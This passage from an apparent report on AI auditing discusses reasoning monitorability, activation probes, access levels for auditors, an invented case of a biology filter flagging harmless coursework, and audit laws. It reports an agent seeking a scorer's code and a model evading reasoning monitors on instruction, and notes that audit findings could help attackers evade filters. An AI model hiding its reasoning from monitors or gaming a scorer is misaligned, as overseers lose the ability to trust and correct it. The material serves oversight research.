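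The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Investigators can't answer these questions from an agent's explanation of why it sought the scorer's code.

### When a model writes less of its reasoning

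Investigations like this one will have less evidence if models stop writing down their reasons. In September, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a second model was less able to work out from the text what the first had done. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint or make some other change to the task, measure whether it affects the answer, and check whether the second model can detect that effect from the reasoning. This gives them a known cause to check the reasoning against.

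Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. When researchers compared longer passages of equal length, the gap between the models largely closed in three of the tests but remained in two others. One of those two was a set of health questions, where the added material shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

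Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI told its models to follow odd rules there, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When told not to think about a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. It sometimes evaded monitoring when instructed to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

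Most of the evasion occurred when researchers asked for it, so these results don't mean that Astra usually hides its motives. A monitor given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol, in one test because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily. A monitor given both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the findings underline the need for auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning, and names activation monitoring as one alternative OpenAI is investigating. A model that answers correctly while writing about a desk must compute the answer somewhere, so its activations probably contain information that the text leaves out, though a probe may not be able to find it. Less informative writing is a reason to try reading the internals, but it doesn't show that they have become easier to read.

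Astra's architecture may complicate an audit. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once. An auditor who traced an effect to a particular layer would also have to say on which pass it occurred. Several AI safety experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its writing.

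The tests with added hints could help show whether a model's activations reveal influences that its written reasoning omits. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish cases in which a hint changed the answer but didn't appear in the reasoning from cases in which the hint had no effect. They would need to test the probe on unfamiliar kinds of hints, because a probe that only detected the presence of a hint wouldn't show whether the hint had affected the answer.

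## What access and controls an audit needs

Only OpenAI, or someone it gives access to, could train such a probe on GPT-6 Astra, because nobody else has the model's activations. Most audits face a similar limit. What an auditor can fairly claim about a flag depends on what they were able to see and change.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether *Bacillus anthracis* is a rod or a sphere, and the chatbot's biology filter flags the question. The bacterium causes anthrax, but its shape is in any microbiology textbook. The filter is a probe on the language model's activations, and it flags any text that scores above 0.80. The auditor suspects that the microbe's name caused the flag.

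### Five levels of access

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The flag disappears when the question names a harmless bacterium | The question barely crossed the threshold |
| Logs with scores and thresholds | The question scored 0.83, just above the threshold | The activations contained information that this was coursework |
| Activations | A new probe can tell coursework from laboratory work, so that information was present | The filter's score depended on that information |
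| Weights, with permission to intervene | Replacing the activations at the microbe's name cancels the flag | The filter learned this cue from unbalanced training data |
| Training data and version history | Nearly every training text that named the microbe had a harmful label, and the flag first appeared in the March version | Balanced training data would have prevented the flag |

To support the last claim, someone would have to retrain the filter on balanced data and try the question again.

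The table divides access more finely than most of the literature. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals) and white-box access (everything, including weights and permission to retrain). It adds "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data and documentation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes reading a safety classifier's responses as grey-box access and testing the classifier separately from the model as white-box access.

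Auditors don't always gain access in this order. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that an investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt.

An auditor who can only change inputs and see outputs can still learn some of what affects a flag. If changing the microbe's name reliably removes the flag, the name matters, whatever happens inside the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least enough access to run such tests, because they yield concrete evidence about the specific system. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the same model, filter and settings that users get, which an outsider often can't confirm.

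Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence from AI systems by how quickly it disappears. Activations come first, because the hardware may overwrite them before a request has finished. Investigators can usually recover them only if someone set up recording beforehand, though a company that keeps the exact text and the old model can recompute them later. Training data lasts longest, but it usually stays with the developer.

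### A protocol for testing a suspected cause

The auditor should write down the suspected cause, and the result that would count against it, before running the main test. If an auditor tests 20 possible causes, none of them real, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one cause will appear to matter is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An auditor who doesn't yet suspect a particular cause can search for one in half of the questions and test it on the other half.

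The test needs matched controls, and the natural choice here is the same question about *Bacillus subtilis*, a harmless relative found in soil. It also needs random controls, because an unrelated change might flip a borderline flag. If the audit changes the wording, the auditor can replace some other word chosen at random. If it intervenes on the internals, the auditor can alter the same number of randomly chosen activations, and should repeat this far more often than Frank did with ten random heads. If it trains a new probe, training on shuffled labels shows how well the probe can do when there is no real pattern to learn.

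The audit next needs kinds of input that were not used in the search. Questions from hospital staff, or questions with a long article attached, would test whether the result holds more widely, while new coursework questions would show only that it holds for coursework.

The auditor also has to identify the exact version of the model, filter and threshold being tested, because a provider may update a system without announcing it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties each observed behaviour to the version and settings that produced it. They call this model version attestation and describe it as a missing capability. An insider can record cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if a file changes. An outsider can run the same small set of borderline questions at the start and end of the test, which may reveal an update but can't rule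 one out.

The auditor should repeat the test after every update. If only the threshold has changed, the auditor can apply the new one to the saved scores without running the model again. If the model is new, the auditor needs to repeat the whole test, including the search for the responsible components, which may have moved. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when one of them is no longer met.

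### Turning a vague finding into a precise one

An auditor's claim about a filter can be checked only if it identifies the version and defines a proper reaction. "The filter overreacts to the names of dangerous microbes" does neither. "The filter wrongly flagged 23% of harmless questions that named a pathogen" is better, but it has no comparison, and the filter might flag 23% of all biology questions, whether or not they name a pathogen.

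Suppose the auditor has 400 coursework questions that two biologists judged harmless, and writes each in two versions, one naming a pathogen and the other a harmless relative. The filter flags both versions of 24 questions, only the pathogen version of 68, and only the harmless version of 8. That makes 92 flags with a pathogen (23%) and 32 without (8%). The difference and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, are

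difference = (68 − 8) / 400 = 15 percentage points

standard error = √(68 + 8 − (68 − 8)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 2 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 11 to 19 points.

The auditor then takes the 68 questions that the filter flagged only with the pathogen's name. At a layer well before the one the probe reads, the auditor replaces the activations at the name with those from the harmless version. A final test uses 200 questions from hospital staff. The finding could now read:

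> Version 4.1 of the filter, with a threshold of 0.80, flagged 92 of 400 harmless coursework questions that named a pathogen. It flagged 32 of the same questions when they named a harmless relative instead, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 19). Replacing the activations at the name in layer 20 cancelled 41 of 68 flags (60%, interval 48% to 71%). Replacing the same number of activations at randomly chosen later words cancelled 5. On 200 questions from hospital staff, the difference was 3 points (interval −2 to 8), so the effect may be much smaller there or absent. We tested short English questions between 3 and 5 March and did not test harmful ones.

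All 68 flags disappeared when the auditor changed the name in the text, so the 27 that remained after the replacement also depended on the name. They probably remained because, by layer 20, the model had already carried enough information from the name into its representations of later words.

The intervals account only for chance variation in which questions the auditor used, and they are valid only if the questions are independent. If the auditor had made the 400 questions from 20 templates, and all the questions from one template behaved alike, the test would have only 20 independent observations. The first interval would then be about 4.5 times as wide, from −3 to 33 points, so there might be no effect. The intervals also don't account for mistakes by the two biologists, whose standard may differ from the company's policy.

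### When the company audits its own filter

The company that runs a filter usually has the best access to it and decides which results to publish. It may also be at fault. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has logs but no weights, and reaches a conclusion with medium confidence. A regulator who sees only the assistant's outputs can't tell whether the cause lies in the model or in its inputs. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned examples in its own fine-tuning data, with high confidence. A less honest provider could have withheld that finding, and neither the firm nor the regulator could have proved that the provider's data was the cause.

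Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to choose their own measures, not just check those the company selected. The company could correct factual errors in the report but not influence its conclusions. They also propose disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, though the arguments for independence can be judged on their merits.

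Even an independent auditor has to trust the company to some extent. If the company supplies the weights, the auditor needs a way to check that the deployed system uses them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. In their scheme, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for an extended period, could watch the filter being updated, compare the audited version with the one in service, and repeat a test the same day. Weights and user data wouldn't have to leave the company. The evaluator would also have more time. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations.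 A week might be enough to show that a microbe's name changes whether a request is flagged, but probably not to find the components responsible and test them on new kinds of questions.

Embedding an evaluator in a company doesn't make them independent. An evaluator who needs the company's goodwill to keep working there may soften a finding, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from publishing it. They would be more credible if someone else paid them, if the company couldn't end the placement over an unwelcome result, and if the contract guaranteed publication of at least a summary.

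### When a finding could help people evade the filter

A precise finding about a false positive can also help an attacker. If a biology filter depends heavily on pathogen names, someone with a harmful request has a reason to leave them out. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked thresholds, test prompts and known weaknesses could help people get past classifiers. They propose letting evaluators examine such material in a monitored environment, with access that expires and a record of what each person opened.

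The results could follow the same pattern. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full report for the company's board and executives, and in some cases for regulators, with a summary or redacted version for the public. In the invented case, the public version could include the flag rates, intervals, software version and scope, but omit the list of microbes and the layer. Students and teachers would learn that the filter often blocks harmless coursework, and an attacker would learn little more than they could from a few test questions. Findings about harmful requests that the filter misses should be kept more secret, at least until the company has fixed the problem.

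Redaction also gives a company a way to hide embarrassing results, and outsiders can't check a test whose prompts they have never seen. A second auditor with access to the full report could rerun part of the test and say publicly whether the summary is fair. Hiring a second auditor costs more, but without one the public has to trust whoever decided what to remove.

### What laws and companies' pledges require

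None of the three sets of rules below requires a company to explain an individual flag, and only the European Union's rules explicitly mention access to a model's internals.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the first state to require regular audits when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year or face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

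Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An auditor might confirm that a company runs the biology filter its plan describes, without asking why the filter flagged a student. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The audit provisions don't mention activations or weights, so an auditor who wanted them would have to argue that the audit required them. The developer may also forbid copying and restrict note-taking, which would make an interchange test hard to document.

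The Act only partly resolves the two conflicts. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer also makes the redactions, though it must describe and justify them. State officials receive a redacted copy too. The Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests, but doesn't clearly entitle them to one.

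California's law regulates auditors more than developers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. An auditor can't assign anyone who worked for the audited company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. The law gives auditors no right of access, but their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. If a company refused an auditor access to its filter's scores, the auditor would have to disclose this if the gap was material. The report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

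The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 92*, a page on the relevant part of the EU's AI Act, explains that the purpose must be to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. Providers that refuse access can be fined, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

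*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights and for access to "inspect and modify the system state" while it runs, which would cover ablation and interchange tests. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider can't see the test questions and adjust its filter to them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

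The Commission may use these powers, but it doesn't have to audit every model. The regulation lets it request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but doesn't mention separate safety classifiers. Evaluators would have a good argument for including a filter like the one in the invented case, because it reads the model's own activations. The argument would be weaker for a separate language model that screens requests before they reach the main one.

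In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed the company to accepting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Because these pledges are voluntary, they give users no legal right to an explanation of a flag, and regulators can't enforce them as they could a law. The evaluators' usefulness for auditing routing decisions will depend largely on whether they may alter a model's activations as well as read them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.
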